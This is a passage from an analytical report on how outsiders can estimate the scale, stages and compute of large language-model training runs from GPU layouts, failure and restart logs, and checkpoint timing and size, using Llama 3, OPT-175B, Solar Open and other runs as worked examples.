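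The layout also helps to explain utilisation. Pipeline ranks sit idle while the pipeline fills at the start of each step and empties at the end. With 16 ranks and eight model chunks on each, the ratio of idle to working time is 15 / (8 × the number of passages per copy). In the 8,192-GPU layout each copy processes 32 passages per step, so the ratio is 6%. In the 16,384-GPU layout each copy gets only 16, because Meta kept the total batch constant, and the ratio doubles to 12%. Chu and colleagues report 5% and 12%, and this increase accounts for most of the fall in speed from 430 to 400 TFLOP/s.

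Longer passages would have made this idle time far worse. A batch of 16.8 million tokens contains only 128 passages of 131,072 tokens. With 128 copies of the model, each copy would get one passage per step, and by the same formula its GPUs would spend nearly twice as long idle as working. Meta therefore reduced the number of copies from 128 to 8, which gave each copy 16 passages again, and split every passage 16 ways, so each GPU still handled 8,192 tokens at a time.

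The long-context stage is easy to recognise in the launch settings, where context parallelism rises from 1 to 16 and data parallelism falls from 128 to 8. An outsider could estimate the new passage length by multiplying the old one by 16. But the GPU count doesn't change, so a scheduler's job trace would show the same 16,384 GPUs before and after. An operator could therefore give inspectors the GPU count without revealing this part of the recipe.

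Layouts are less informative about model size. Llama 3's weights take up only about 6 GB of the 80 GB on each GPU, since the computation in progress also needs memory, and the same layout could have held a somewhat larger or smaller model. Comparison with a similar run may help. Slides by Narayanan show that Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B with eight-way tensor parallelism, 12 pipeline ranks and 64 copies, for a total of 6,144 GPUs. That is 96 GPUs per copy, or 3.5 billion parameters per GPU. At the same ratio, Llama 3's 128 GPUs per copy would hold 453 billion parameters, which is 12% too high. The estimate is fairly close, but both are dense models trained on H100s, and two cases are too few to tell how often the method would work.

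### The order of the stages

Meta describes three stages of pre-training for the 405B model. Initial pre-training covered most of the tokens. Long-context training then increased the passage length from 8,192 tokens to about 131,000 in six increments. In the last stage, annealing, Meta lowered the learning rate to zero and increased the share of its best data in the training mix.

ByteDance's engineers divide the work into five stages. Wan and colleagues report the smaller data-parallel size, the code changes and the extra machines listed in the table below. The other signs in the table are inferences from what each stage involves.

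| ByteDance's stage | What happens | Likely sign in the job's records | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | A small text-only run tests changes to the algorithm | Few GPUs, a smaller data-parallel size and frequent code changes | No separate stage described |
| General | The model trains on a broad range of text at full scale | A jump in GPU count, then faster steps as engineers improve the code | Initial pre-training |
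| Enhance | Engineers add weight to science, code and mathematics, or introduce images | New data settings, with extra code if there are images | Changes to the mixture during initial pre-training |
| Long context | Passages grow, for example from 8,000 tokens to 256,000 | More machines, or a new layout on the same ones | A new layout on 16,384 GPUs |
| Anneal (optional) | The model trains on selected specialist or synthetic data | New data settings near the end | Annealing |

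The long-context row shows that a sign of a training stage at one developer may not apply to another. ByteDance adds machines as passages get longer, so a job trace that records only GPU counts might reveal the long-context stage, but the same kind of trace from Meta would not.

Step counts, batch sizes and GPU layouts reveal even less about the data mixture. During initial pre-training, Meta increased the share of non-English text and mathematics, added more recent web pages, and cut back on data it had found to be low quality. None of these changes requires a different batch size or GPU layout. The final mixture was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, but those percentages can't be calculated from step counts.

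Developers may also rearrange the stages, as Wan and colleagues note, and DeepSeek's recent schedules differ from Meta's in other ways. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on passages of 4,000 tokens, then 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. At 64,000 it also introduced sparse attention, which compares each token with only a selection of the earlier ones. A change in speed at that point could come from the longer passages or the new attention method, and an outsider might struggle to separate the two effects.

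V4.1-Flash started at 64,000 tokens with sparse attention already in place. With its fixed batch size, the later changes fall at these approximate steps:

| Step | Tokens so far | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 278,000 | 28 trillion | The learning rate starts to fall |
| 338,000 | 34 trillion | Passages grow to a million tokens |
| 398,000 | 40 trillion | The learning rate reaches its final value |
| 447,000 | 45 trillion | Pre-training ends |

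About a quarter of the tokens came after the move to million-token passages, compared with roughly 5% in Llama 3's long-context stage. Assuming a brief final stage like Llama 3's would put its start too late and underestimate the compute it took.

### Two token counts that look a thousandfold too small

Meta's paper reports using batches of 4 million tokens for the first 252 million tokens, which would take only 63 steps. These figures make little sense as printed. Meta used the small batch to stabilise early training, but it was also raising the learning rate gradually over the first 8,000 steps. After 63 steps the learning rate would still have been below 1% of its peak, so the smaller batch would not yet have done much good. If the figure were 252 billion tokens, the small batch would have lasted about 60,000 steps, well past the warm-up.

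The other figure is the length of annealing, which Meta gives as the final 40 million tokens. At 16 million tokens per step, that is less than three steps. Yet Meta reports that during annealing it lowered the learning rate steadily to zero, changed the data mixture, and averaged several checkpoints to produce the final model. If the true figure is 40 billion, annealing took about 2,400 steps, enough for all of that. In the same paper, Meta also describes annealing a half-trained 8B model on 40 billion tokens to test the quality of new datasets.

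A reader commenting on the Hugging Face page for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also calculated the 63 batches and asked Meta to clarify, but the page shows no reply. Without a correction from Meta, "billion" remains an inference in both places. The evidence is stronger for annealing, because the printed number is almost too small for the procedure that Meta describes.

Changing 252 million to 252 billion lowers the planned token total by only 3%, from 17.3 trillion to 16.8 trillion, so an inspector estimating compute could ignore the difference. But it matters to a competitor copying the recipe, who would keep the small batch for a few minutes with the first figure and for several days with the second.

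## What failures and restarts show

Step counts and GPU layouts describe a run as planned, but in practice a large job stops every few hours. Some of these stops are hardware failures, which happen at a rate that depends mainly on how many machines are running, so counting them gives a rough idea of the run's scale. Others are manual restarts, which show when engineers changed the method. Many records mix the two, and an outsider who confuses them will get both the scale and the method wrong.

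### Llama 3's 466 interruptions

Meta counted 466 interruptions in a 54-day snapshot of Llama 3 405B's pre-training, 47 of them planned. It attributes the 419 unexpected interruptions to 18 causes. The table below groups these causes, with percentages recalculated from the counts.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory (HBM3) | 72 | 17.2% |
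| Other GPU faults, including silent data corruption | 48 | 11.5% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a server | 32 | 7.6% |
| Other server parts | 21 | 5.0% |
| Communication timeouts, cause unknown | 7 | 1.7% |
| Other dependencies | 2 | 0.5% |

Meta's table lists faulty GPUs as the cause of 30.1% of unexpected interruptions, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The mistake carries over into the paper's text, which gives 58.7% as the share caused by all GPU problems. Those causes add up to 268 interruptions, or 64%. The 30.1% is probably wrong rather than the count of 148, since the table's 18 counts add up to exactly 419 and the printed percentages to only 95%.

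Wan and colleagues cite these figures but mistakenly write that hardware failures occurred about every 2.78 hours. That interval is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including planned stops and software bugs. GPU faults, server faults and unplanned maintenance account for 321 of them, or about one every four hours.

A competitor would probably most want a breakdown of the 47 planned interruptions. Some were for automated maintenance, such as firmware upgrades. Others were for changes operators made to the configuration or dataset, which are part of the training recipe. Meta gives only the total, so its failure data reveals a lot about its hardware but very little about how it trained the model.

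A failure table can also identify the chip. The rows for HBM3 memory rule out the A100, which uses an older type. This removes one of the larger possible errors in a compute estimate. Error messages can reveal the hardware too. In *L4*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 428 failed training jobs on a cloud service they call "Platform-X". They found that hardware faults were the most common cause and users' mistakes the second, but withheld the exact shares for privacy reasons. Yet one error message they quote, "Aicore kernel execute failed", comes from Huawei's Ascend chips, and several of the authors work at Huawei Cloud.

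### GPU-hours per failure

Dividing a run's GPU time by its failures gives a rate that can be compared with other runs. For Llama 3:

16,384 GPUs × 1,296 hours ÷ 419 failures ≈ 50,700 GPU-hours per failure

This count includes every unexpected stop, regardless of cause, because an outsider who could see only when a job restarted would also have to count them all.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* rounds the result of the same calculation to one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, it projects a failure every 30 minutes on 100,000 GPUs and every three minutes on a million. Epoch AI describes this as the failure rate of a single H100, which overstates how often the chip fails, since GPU faults alone stopped Llama 3 only once per 79,000 GPU-hours. The 50,000-hour figure is the right one for predicting how often a whole job will stop, because it also counts other causes.

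OPT-175B did far worse: Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures and estimate that there were 70 or more automatic ones. A total of 105 restarts in 63 days on 992 GPUs works out to one per 14,300 GPU-hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, also uses the total of 105 and reports a rate of one restart every 14 hours.

That total is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues inferred the number of automatic restarts instead of counting them. They subtracted the 35 manual restarts from the more than 100 machines they had taken out of service, which works only if each restart removed about one machine. *Leto* (2026), which proposes a faster way to recover from faults, cites evidence that many failures require no replacement. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs and 73% in a study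 of 256 GPUs. If OPT-175B had many failures of this kind, its true failure rate was higher than one per 14,300 GPU-hours.

OPT-175B's poor rate might be due to a new cluster, since hardware tends to fail more often in its first months, or to a team with little experience of running jobs this large. Its older chips don't explain the rate. *Leto* cites a production study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the A100s that OPT-175B used.

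Lablup's cluster of 504 B200s had 17 failures in 55 days, or one per 39,100 GPU-hours. A cluster that averages 17 failures in 55 days could easily have 10 or 25 by chance. The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *From Detection to Recovery* also counts 14 periods of downtime, 21 failures of individual servers and 23 training sessions that ended abnormally. Depending on the count used, the rate ranges from one per 47,500 GPU-hours to one per 27,000.

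Other large clusters have rates inside and outside this range. Reflection AI trained its Beam model on 6,144 GPUs, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 103 recoveries in 20.2 days of running, or one per 28,900 GPU-hours. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or one per 83,500 GPU-hours at eight GPUs per server. For a job on 100,000 GPUs, they report a failure every 18 minutes, or one per 30,000 GPU-hours. The rate per GPU therefore isn't constant even within one company.

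Failure rates also vary within a single cluster. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 months of data from two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s between them. The larger cluster averaged 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days, or one per 29,500 GPU-hours, and the smaller one averaged 2.34, or one per 82,000. Over the period, the larger cluster's 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5. Some of this variation came from better detection, because each new health check exposed faults that had gone unnoticed.

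Kokolis and colleagues projected that a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours. The Llama 3 training run, which used the same number of newer GPUs, failed every 3.1 hours. Kokolis and colleagues also report an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their data. At 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days, such a job should run for about 29 hours between failures. An outsider who calculated the failure rate from the 7.9-hour average would get 8,100 GPU-hours per failure.

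### Estimating a hidden GPU count

An outsider who knows how often a job fails, but not how large it is, can turn the calculation around:

GPUs ≈ failures per hour × GPU-hours per failure

The second number has to come from some other run. The table shows what happens if it comes from Llama 3.

| Run | Failures per day | Estimated GPUs | Actual GPUs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 1.7 | 3,500 | 992 | 3.5 times too high |
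| Solar Open (Lablup's cluster) | 0.31 | 650 | 504 | 1.3 times too high |
| Beam | 5.1 | 10,800 | 6,144 | 1.8 times too high |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 9.4 | 19,900 | about 32,800 | 1.6 times too low |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | 80 | 169,000 | 100,000 | 1.7 times too high |

Four of the five estimates are within a factor of two, which is better than might be expected from such a crude method. The exception is OPT-175B, and an outsider can't know in advance whether a hidden run resembles it. Using OPT-175B's rate, the estimate for Llama 3 would be 4,600 GPUs instead of 16,384. A margin of three to four times in either direction therefore seems reasonable, although the worst pairing here, OPT-175B with Meta's 32,000-GPU job, is off by a factor of nearly six.

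An estimate this rough could expose a large lie, but it can't settle whether a run crossed a compute threshold. If a developer declared 1,000 GPUs and its log showed Llama 3's eight failures a day, the declared cluster would be failing once per 3,100 GPU-hours, several times the rate of OPT-175B. An inspector would have good reason to ask about undeclared machines. A log with far too few failures would also be suspicious, since someone might have edited it.

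A failure table can also reveal how long a run lasted. Salpekar and colleagues' table for the job on 32,000 GPUs adds up to 678 interruptions. At 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers, 4,096 servers would have about 9.4 a day, so the table covers some 72 days. That makes 57 million GPU-hours, nearly twice what Meta lists for Llama 3 405B, though Salpekar and colleagues call the job "recurring", so the total may cover more than one run. They also describe tracing a hardware fault to 32 corrupted parameters "out of 2T total" in a single expert, which incidentally reveals that the model was a mixture of experts with two trillion parameters.

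### Separating failures from other restarts

These estimates depend on counting only failures. Lablup's logs contain 224 launches of multi-server training sessions over 73 days. Treating every launch as a failure would give an estimate of about 5,000 GPUs, ten times the real number, even using the cluster's own failure rate.

Many of those launches were repeated attempts to recover from a single problem. Lablup's software retried failed jobs automatically, and in one case a job failed 30 times in a row after 25 hours of successful training. Automatic retries are easy to recognise if the log includes times. The gap between them was nearly always 10 or 11 minutes, while the gap before a manual restart ranged from 0 to 430 minutes.

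Software may also restart a run when the hardware is working properly. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a set of open-source language models, describes a monitor that resumes training from a checkpoint whenever the loss jumps. Near step 200,520 the jump kept recurring, and the monitor resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times. Training got past this point only after a rollback to step 200,000. If counted as hardware failures, forty restarts in one day would imply a cluster of about 84,000 GPUs at Llama 3's failure rate. The repeated step number distinguishes these restarts from unrelated hardware failures, which would be very unlikely to keep occurring at the same point in training.

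The amount of lost work helps to distinguish deliberate stops from unexpected failures. Operators at Lablup's cluster tended to stop a job just after it had saved a checkpoint, losing three to six minutes of progress, while unexpected failures could erase two or three hours. A log that gives the last step before each stop and the first step after it may therefore be enough to tell which kind most restarts were, even if nobody labelled them.

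### The restarts that ByteDance's engineers chose

In a table covering 778,135 training jobs over three months, Wan and colleagues list 55,365 incidents and label 9,582 of them, or 17.3%, as manual restarts to change code or data. The most common symptom, with 19,968 cases, was a CUDA error, a fault reported by Nvidia's GPU software. The table gives no GPU counts or running times, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it. It shows that ByteDance's engineers change their code often, but not what any one model needed, because it pools so many jobs, most of them presumably small.

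Wan and colleagues plot ten days of a single training job that ran on 1,000 GPUs and launched 28 times. At Llama 3's failure rate, a job that size would fail about five times in ten days, and at OPT-175B's rate, about 17 times. That leaves 10 to 22 of the 27 restarts for engineers' changes. Wan and colleagues confirm that both infrastructure problems and manual adjustments interrupted the job, but don't say how many interruptions each caused.

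The plot also shows how engineers checked their work. After installing faster code, they sometimes deliberately went back several steps and repeated them to confirm that the new code produced exactly the same loss. When it did, the repeated stretch of the curve overlaps the original. A rival who sees a perfect overlap followed by higher speed can conclude that the change improved efficiency without altering the mathematics of training. If the repeated steps give a different loss, the engineers may have changed the data or a setting, as OPT-175B's team did when its loss diverged.

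Two production runs, each on 9,600 GPUs, allow a comparison between types of model:

| | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | over 70 billion | over 200 billion |
| Length of run | three months | one month |
| Incidents | 175 | 125 |
| Manual restarts | 20 (11.4%) | 31 (24.8%) |
| Returns to an older version of the code | 12 (6.9%) | 14 (11.2%) |
| Rise in utilisation during the run | 1.25 times | 1.58 times |

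The percentages understate the difference. Engineers restarted the dense run about once every four or five days and the mixture-of-experts run about once a day. Wan and colleagues explain that the research community has already optimised dense model training, whereas a mixture of experts needs a lot of custom work, such as new GPU code and ways of spreading the load evenly. This work raised utilisation more but also caused more faults. Frequent manual restarts together with fast-rising utilisation may therefore mean that a team is training a kind of model it hasn't yet mastered, though two runs from one company are weak evidence for a general rule.

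The table can't also give a reliable failure rate, because it includes only incidents that ByteDance resolved in four particular ways and has no row for failures that went away after a simple retry. Dividing the dense run's GPU time by its 155 other incidents gives one per 134,000 GPU-hours, which is better than any rate above but based on an incomplete count.

### What a jump in utilisation tells a rival

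ByteDance's engineers started both runs with a basic version of the training code and improved it as they went. Each jump in the utilisation curve marks when they installed a more efficient version. The published curves show only relative utilisation, so a rise of 1.58 times could mean an increase from 19% to 30% or from 28% to 44%. A rival can still see when each improvement arrived and how large it was in relative terms. If the curve jumps by 20% on chips similar to the rival's, there is probably a 20% gain that the rival's engineers could look for, though the curve doesn't show which change produced it.

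The rise also affects compute estimates. If utilisation rose steadily to 1.58 times its starting value over the mixture-of-experts run, applying the final value to the whole month would overestimate the compute by about 22%. For the dense run, the overestimate would be 11%.

Utilisation can rise after a restart even if the code hasn't changed. After restarts of the Beam run, utilisation took a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal level. Comparing the first few minutes after a restart with the next hour would therefore show a large improvement that was only the job warming up. A fair comparison is between the level before the restart and the level the job settles at afterwards.

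Reflection AI counts this warm-up against utilisation rather than effective training time, so the choice of utilisation figure matters. It reports 21% for steady running and 18% averaged over all the steps the job executed. With the 18% average, the hardware formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for Beam's pre-training, 8% more than the 3.3 × 10^24 from the model formula. With the 21% figure, it gives 27% more than the model formula.

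Even a lasting change in speed can have an ordinary cause. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat. One of ByteDance's jobs lost speed after a diagnostic tool accidentally removed a limit on the GPUs' clock frequency, which led the GPUs to slow themselves down. Correcting a fault like that would look just like an improvement in the code. Longer passages can also lower utilisation. Beam's median utilisation was 13.7% on passages of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% on passages of 512,000, but part of that drop occurs because Reflection AI's formula doesn't count the work the chips do on attention.

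A new stage of training may first show up as lost time. Late in ByteDance's two runs, the engineers installed code for long-context training that they had never used before, and it failed several times. Effective training time, measured over a sliding one-hour window, began to swing more widely, and the cumulative figure fell slightly. Wan and colleagues attribute the decline both to this code and to hardware that had become less reliable after months of use, so an outsider who saw only the curve could guess from the timing that a new stage had begun but couldn't be sure.

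A deliberate relaunch may leave the training recipe unchanged. Reflection AI restarted Beam's training job for the last 20% of steps with fixes that included better detection of faulty hardware, new alert thresholds and a different checkpoint frequency. Effective training time rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. The fixes saved a lot of GPU time, but a competitor trying to copy the model's abilities would learn nothing from them.

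### What automation removes from the record

ByteDance's system now avoids many planned restarts by applying changes when a failure has already stopped the job. Engineers stop the job at once for an urgent bug fix, but less urgent changes wait for the next failure. If nothing fails within a set period, such as 24 hours, the system restarts the job to apply them.

Large runs fail so often that this period rarely passes without an interruption. At Llama 3's rate of nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day, the chance of a full day without one is about 1 in 2,300, assuming they occur at random. Almost every non-urgent change would therefore be made during a restart after a failure, and a log of restarts would list only the failure. On Lablup's much smaller cluster, which had a failure about every three days, roughly three-quarters of such changes would still need their own restart. If ByteDance's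 counts of 20 and 31 manual restarts leave out changes merged into other restarts, its engineers changed the code more often than the table shows.

The restarts that remain are also harder to see. ByteDance can replace the training code without releasing the machines, so a scheduler's job trace would probably show one continuous job. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, resuming this way took 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds for stopping and requeuing the job. A pause of about a minute would still show up in readings taken every 15 or 30 seconds, but not in hourly averages.

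Salpekar and colleagues describe a system at Meta that divides a training job into replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, while the others keep training. On 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after each failure from ten minutes to three and raised effective training time from 44% to 80%. With such a system, an estimate of the number of GPUs based on restarts of the whole job would be far too low.

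When a job keeps running through a failure instead of restarting, the drop in tokens per step while a replica is down shows how many replicas there are. If tokens per step fall by 5%, for instance, the job probably has 20 replicas. These drops also mean that multiplying the number of steps by the full batch size slightly overestimates the amount of training data.

Automated recovery also gives engineers fewer reasons to write logbook entries. OPT-175B's team restarted its run by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures alone, whereas Llama 3's run needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days. But ByteDance keeps a database of every code change so that its engineers can trace and reproduce each version. An inspector who wanted a run's history would have to ask for that database, since the restarts no longer show it.

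## What checkpoint timing and size show

When a run fails, it loses all progress since its last checkpoint, so a team that expects frequent failures has reason to save often. Each save writes a file whose size depends mainly on the number of parameters. Storage systems log the timing and size of these saves, so outsiders can observe both without access to the training program. The size is a much better clue to how large the model is than the timing is to how often the run fails.

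### The best interval between saves

Suppose a run saves every t seconds, each save stops training for δ seconds, and failures arrive at random, M seconds apart on average. Saving takes up a share δ/t of the time. A failure can strike at any point between two saves, so on average it erases half an interval, which costs a further share t/2M. The total share lost is

L = δ/t + t/2M

A longer interval reduces the cost of saving but increases the cost of failures. L is lowest where its derivative, −δ/t² + 1/2M, is zero:

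t = √(2δM)

This is the Young–Daly rule. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) applied it to an IBM mainframe that took 15 seconds to save and failed about every 14.7 hours, and found a best interval of 21 minutes. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) added corrections for machines that fail almost as often as they save. If a save takes five minutes and failures come every 15, Young's formula gives 12.2 minutes and Daly's gives 9.1. Daly also found that restart time has no effect on the best interval.

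Large AI runs seldom need Daly's corrections. If a run fails on average every 3.1 hours, as Llama 3's training did, and each save takes 30 seconds, the rule gives a checkpoint interval of √(2 × 30 × 11,160) = 818 seconds, or about 14 minutes. Daly's version is only 20 seconds shorter. The run would lose 7.3% of its time, half to saving checkpoints and half to repeating work after failures.

An outsider who knows the interval and the failure rate can turn the rule around to estimate the cost of a save:

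δ = t²/2M

A 30-minute interval at the same failure rate would imply a save cost of about 145 seconds.

### Why the inverted rule misleads

That estimate assumes that the engineers chose the best interval, but they have little incentive to be exact. If a save takes 30 seconds, saving every 30 minutes instead of every 14 raises the lost time from 7.3% to 9.7%, which a busy team might accept or never calculate. But an outsider who inferred the save time from the 30-minute interval would get 145 seconds, almost five times too high, because the inverted rule squares the interval. Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes and 100 steps as examples of intervals that teams use, and both look more like round numbers than results of a formula.

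δ can also be misread. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) explains that on large systems a full save runs in the background for several minutes, while training typically stops for only seconds. In the rule, δ is the length of the stop, so an outsider who inferred a δ of 145 seconds and took it for the time needed to write the file would get the speed of the storage wrong.

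For Llama 3, Epoch AI assumed that training stops while Meta's storage receives each checkpoint. At 2 terabytes (TB) per second, each stop lasts 2.4 seconds, which gives a best interval between checkpoints of about four minutes.

Lablup's records allow a test of the rule. *From Detection to Recovery* uses spikes in the data written to storage to identify 523 checkpoint events over 55 days, and profiles 406 save bursts and 20 restart loads. Lablup estimated M at 56.2 hours by dividing the training time by 23 abnormal terminations. The last column below shows the result of applying the inverted rule to the checkpoint intervals Lablup found.

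| Tokens per passage | Saves | Interval | Save time (Lablup's estimate) | Best interval | Save time inferred from interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 466 | 133.5 min | 18 s | 45 min | 159 s |
| 32,000 | 36 | 199 min | 32 s | 60 min | 352 s |
| 100,000 | 21 | 81.5 min | 30 s | 58 min | 59 s |

The inferred save times are between 2 and 11 times too high. For most of the run, the engineers saved about a third as often as they would have under the rule, and lost roughly 0.9% of their training time as a result. In the last stage, how often they saved was much closer to the rule.

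Lablup's save times are also estimates, because its software read the meters only every 30 seconds. An 18-second burst spans 1.6 readings on average (1 + 18/30), so the length of a typical burst can be calculated from the average number of readings per burst. An outsider with equally coarse data could use the same method. However, it measures the writing time rather than the pause in training, so if the GPUs resumed work before the writing finished, the best checkpoint intervals were even shorter than the table shows.

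Failures are also less random than the rule assumes. Young noticed that they cluster, "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't". Lablup's job that failed 30 times in a row fits that description.

### Using saves to count steps

Upstage, the model's developer, almost certainly saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, which would explain the odd interval of 133.5 minutes. Its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives a batch of 28 passages, or 114,688 tokens, per GPU and a final speed of 7,200 tokens per second, evidently also per GPU. At that speed, a step would take 15.9 seconds, and 133.5 minutes would cover 503 steps.

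Each save then marks another 27.5 billion tokens, since the full batch held about 55 million tokens. The 466 saves in the main stage therefore cover about 12.8 trillion tokens, which with 12 billion active parameters gives 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP. This count leaves out most of the work lost to failures, because a run that fails between two saves produces no new checkpoint until it has repeated the lost steps and finished the interval. A few events would still distort the total, such as an extra save before a planned stop or a return to a much older checkpoint.

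An inspector could measure a training run's progress by counting checkpoint saves in a storage log, without seeing the loss or the learning rate. The developer would need to declare the batch size and the number of steps between saves. Because the measurement would depend on that declaration, the inspector would want to compare it with GPU time.

Adding up the intervals also gives a rough effective training time. Counting each of the 523 intervals at the median length for its stage gives 1,185 hours, or 90% of the 55 days. Lablup's total of 1,294 training hours, minus the 22.6 hours lost to failures, would give 96%.

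A rival could learn part of the training recipe from the same log. When Upstage lengthened its passages from 4,000 tokens to 32,000, the time between checkpoints rose by half. If it was saving every 500 steps, each step would have taken 24 seconds, which is a believable slowdown. At 100,000 tokens per passage, the time between checkpoints fell to 81.5 minutes. If Upstage had still been saving every 500 steps, it would have been processing tokens faster than with the shortest passages, so it must have reduced the number of steps between saves. A rival might not guess the passage lengths, but would see that training had three stages and when each began.

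The rival might not need the storage log to learn the interval between saves. In stable training, Lablup's GPUs were busy more than 99% of the time, apart from brief dips that coincided with the saves. Any record of GPU activity detailed enough to show those dips would also show the interval.

### From file size to parameter count

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* gives the usual memory requirements for Adam, a widely used optimiser. Each parameter takes 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser, which normally keeps a more precise 4-byte copy of the weight and two 4-byte running averages. The run recalculates the gradients at every step, so it doesn't need to save them. That leaves 14 bytes per parameter in the checkpoint:

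parameters ≈ checkpoint size in bytes / 14

A model with 405 billion parameters would therefore save about 5.7 TB. Spread evenly over 16,384 GPUs, that is roughly 350 megabytes (MB) each.

The formula's number of bytes per parameter is uncertain. Epoch AI counts only the three 4-byte numbers, because a run can recreate the 2-byte weights by rounding their 4-byte copies. At 12 bytes per parameter, a Llama 3 checkpoint would take up 4.9 TB. An outsider who saw a 5.7 TB checkpoint without knowing its format could estimate the model's size at anywhere from 405 to 473 billion parameters.

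Other choices lead to larger errors. An optimiser that kept one running average instead of two could reduce the total to 8 bytes per parameter, and dividing by 14 would then make a 405-billion-parameter model look like one with 231 billion. A file prepared for release may contain only the 2-byte weights, in which case dividing by 14 would give 58 billion.

Meta discloses that each GPU saved between 1 MB and 4 gigabytes (GB) for Llama 3. The average of 350 MB falls within this range, but the range is too wide to determine the model's size. If every GPU saved 1 MB, the model would have about a billion parameters, and at 4 GB each it would have nearly 5 trillion. The range does show that the saving was unevenly divided among GPUs. Because each GPU saved at most 4 GB, saving 5.7 TB required at least 1,400 GPUs. Epoch AI at one point treats 4 GB as the typical amount per GPU, which would make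 the full checkpoint about 13 times larger than its own estimate of 4.9 TB.

### Testing the method on Solar Open

Lablup's storage measurements and Upstage's description of Solar Open come from separate reports, so we can check the measurements against the description. The model has 102.6 billion parameters, and Upstage trained it with AdamW, a variant of Adam that stores the same running averages. The table shows what an outsider would have inferred from different parts of the storage record.

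| Record | Implied checkpoint | At 12 bytes | At 14 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup's total for one save | 1,295 GB | 108 billion | 92 billion |
| Average per server, times 60 servers | 1,233 GB | 103 billion | 88 billion |
| Growth in stored data, divided by 523 saves | 981 GB | 82 billion | 70 billion |
| One of the 48 busier servers, times 60 | 1,560 GB | 130 billion | 111 billion |
| One of the 12 quieter servers, times 60 | 120 GB | 10 billion | 9 billion |

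Dividing the total written in one save by either 12 or 14 bytes per parameter gives the model's parameter count to within about 10%. Lablup's total equals the average of 20.55 GB per server multiplied by all 63 servers in the cluster, although the training job used only 60. With 60 servers and 12 bytes, the estimate is almost exact. This suggests that Upstage saved the three 4-byte numbers for each parameter and nothing else large, but an outsider who didn't already know the parameter count would have no reason to prefer 12 bytes to 14.

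The method requires data on writes from the whole cluster. Forty-eight servers wrote about 26 GB each and the other twelve about 2 GB each, so an inspector who measured only one server could be wrong by a factor of ten. Using the growth in stored data instead gives an estimate that is too low, perhaps because the engineers deleted some checkpoints.

The number of copies the run writes also matters. Upstage's layout kept six copies of the model, each spread over ten servers. Saving all six would have produced about 7.4 TB of traffic. An outsider who had only the measured 1,233 GB couldn't rule out six copies of a model with 17 billion parameters, although engineers have little reason to save the same data six times.

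The speed of a save is a much poorer guide to model size than its volume. Lablup measured an average of 40.1 GB per second during saves, 16% of the 250 GB per second the storage could accept. The servers all sent their data at once, and a typical write request spent 93% of its two seconds waiting in a queue. An estimate that assumed the maximum speed would put 4.5 TB in an 18-second save, enough for 375 billion parameters at 12 bytes each. The peak rate also fell from about 43 to 31 GB per second over the 55 days, while the volume stayed the same.

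Reads after a restart are no better a guide to checkpoint size, because they include training data as well as the checkpoint. Lablup puts the data loaded at about 200 GB per server, or 12 TB in all. Anyone who took that for a checkpoint would infer a model with a trillion parameters. The 12 TB total is also hard to reconcile with the read speed, which averaged 150.8 GB per second, 21.5% of what the storage could supply. At that speed, the average loading time of 33 minutes would come to about 300 TB. The servers may have fetched the same data many times.

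Storage traffic would have revealed Solar Open's total size but not its training compute, because the model is a mixture of experts with only 12 billion of its 102.6 billion parameters active. Upstage prepared 19.7 trillion tokens for pre-training, and training on them takes 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. An outsider who used the total parameter count would get 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

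### Two runs at Shanghai AI Laboratory

A change in how often a team saves checkpoints may be better evidence about its software than about its hardware. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* compares two of Shanghai AI Laboratory's runs from the spring of 2023, when its engineers still restarted failed jobs by hand. They saved checkpoints more often for the 123-billion-parameter model than for the 104-billion-parameter model they had trained a month earlier.

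The Young–Daly rule predicts a longer interval for the 123B run. On the same storage, an 18% larger checkpoint should take about 18% longer to save, which would lengthen the best interval by 9% if the failure rate stayed the same. The laboratory attributes the shorter interval to improvements in its training software. During the 104B run the software was still under development, and the run lost a lot of progress each time it went back to an earlier checkpoint. For the 123B run the engineers shortened the interval and made it possible for a job to save its current state before shutting down. The run lost less work and progressed more steadily.

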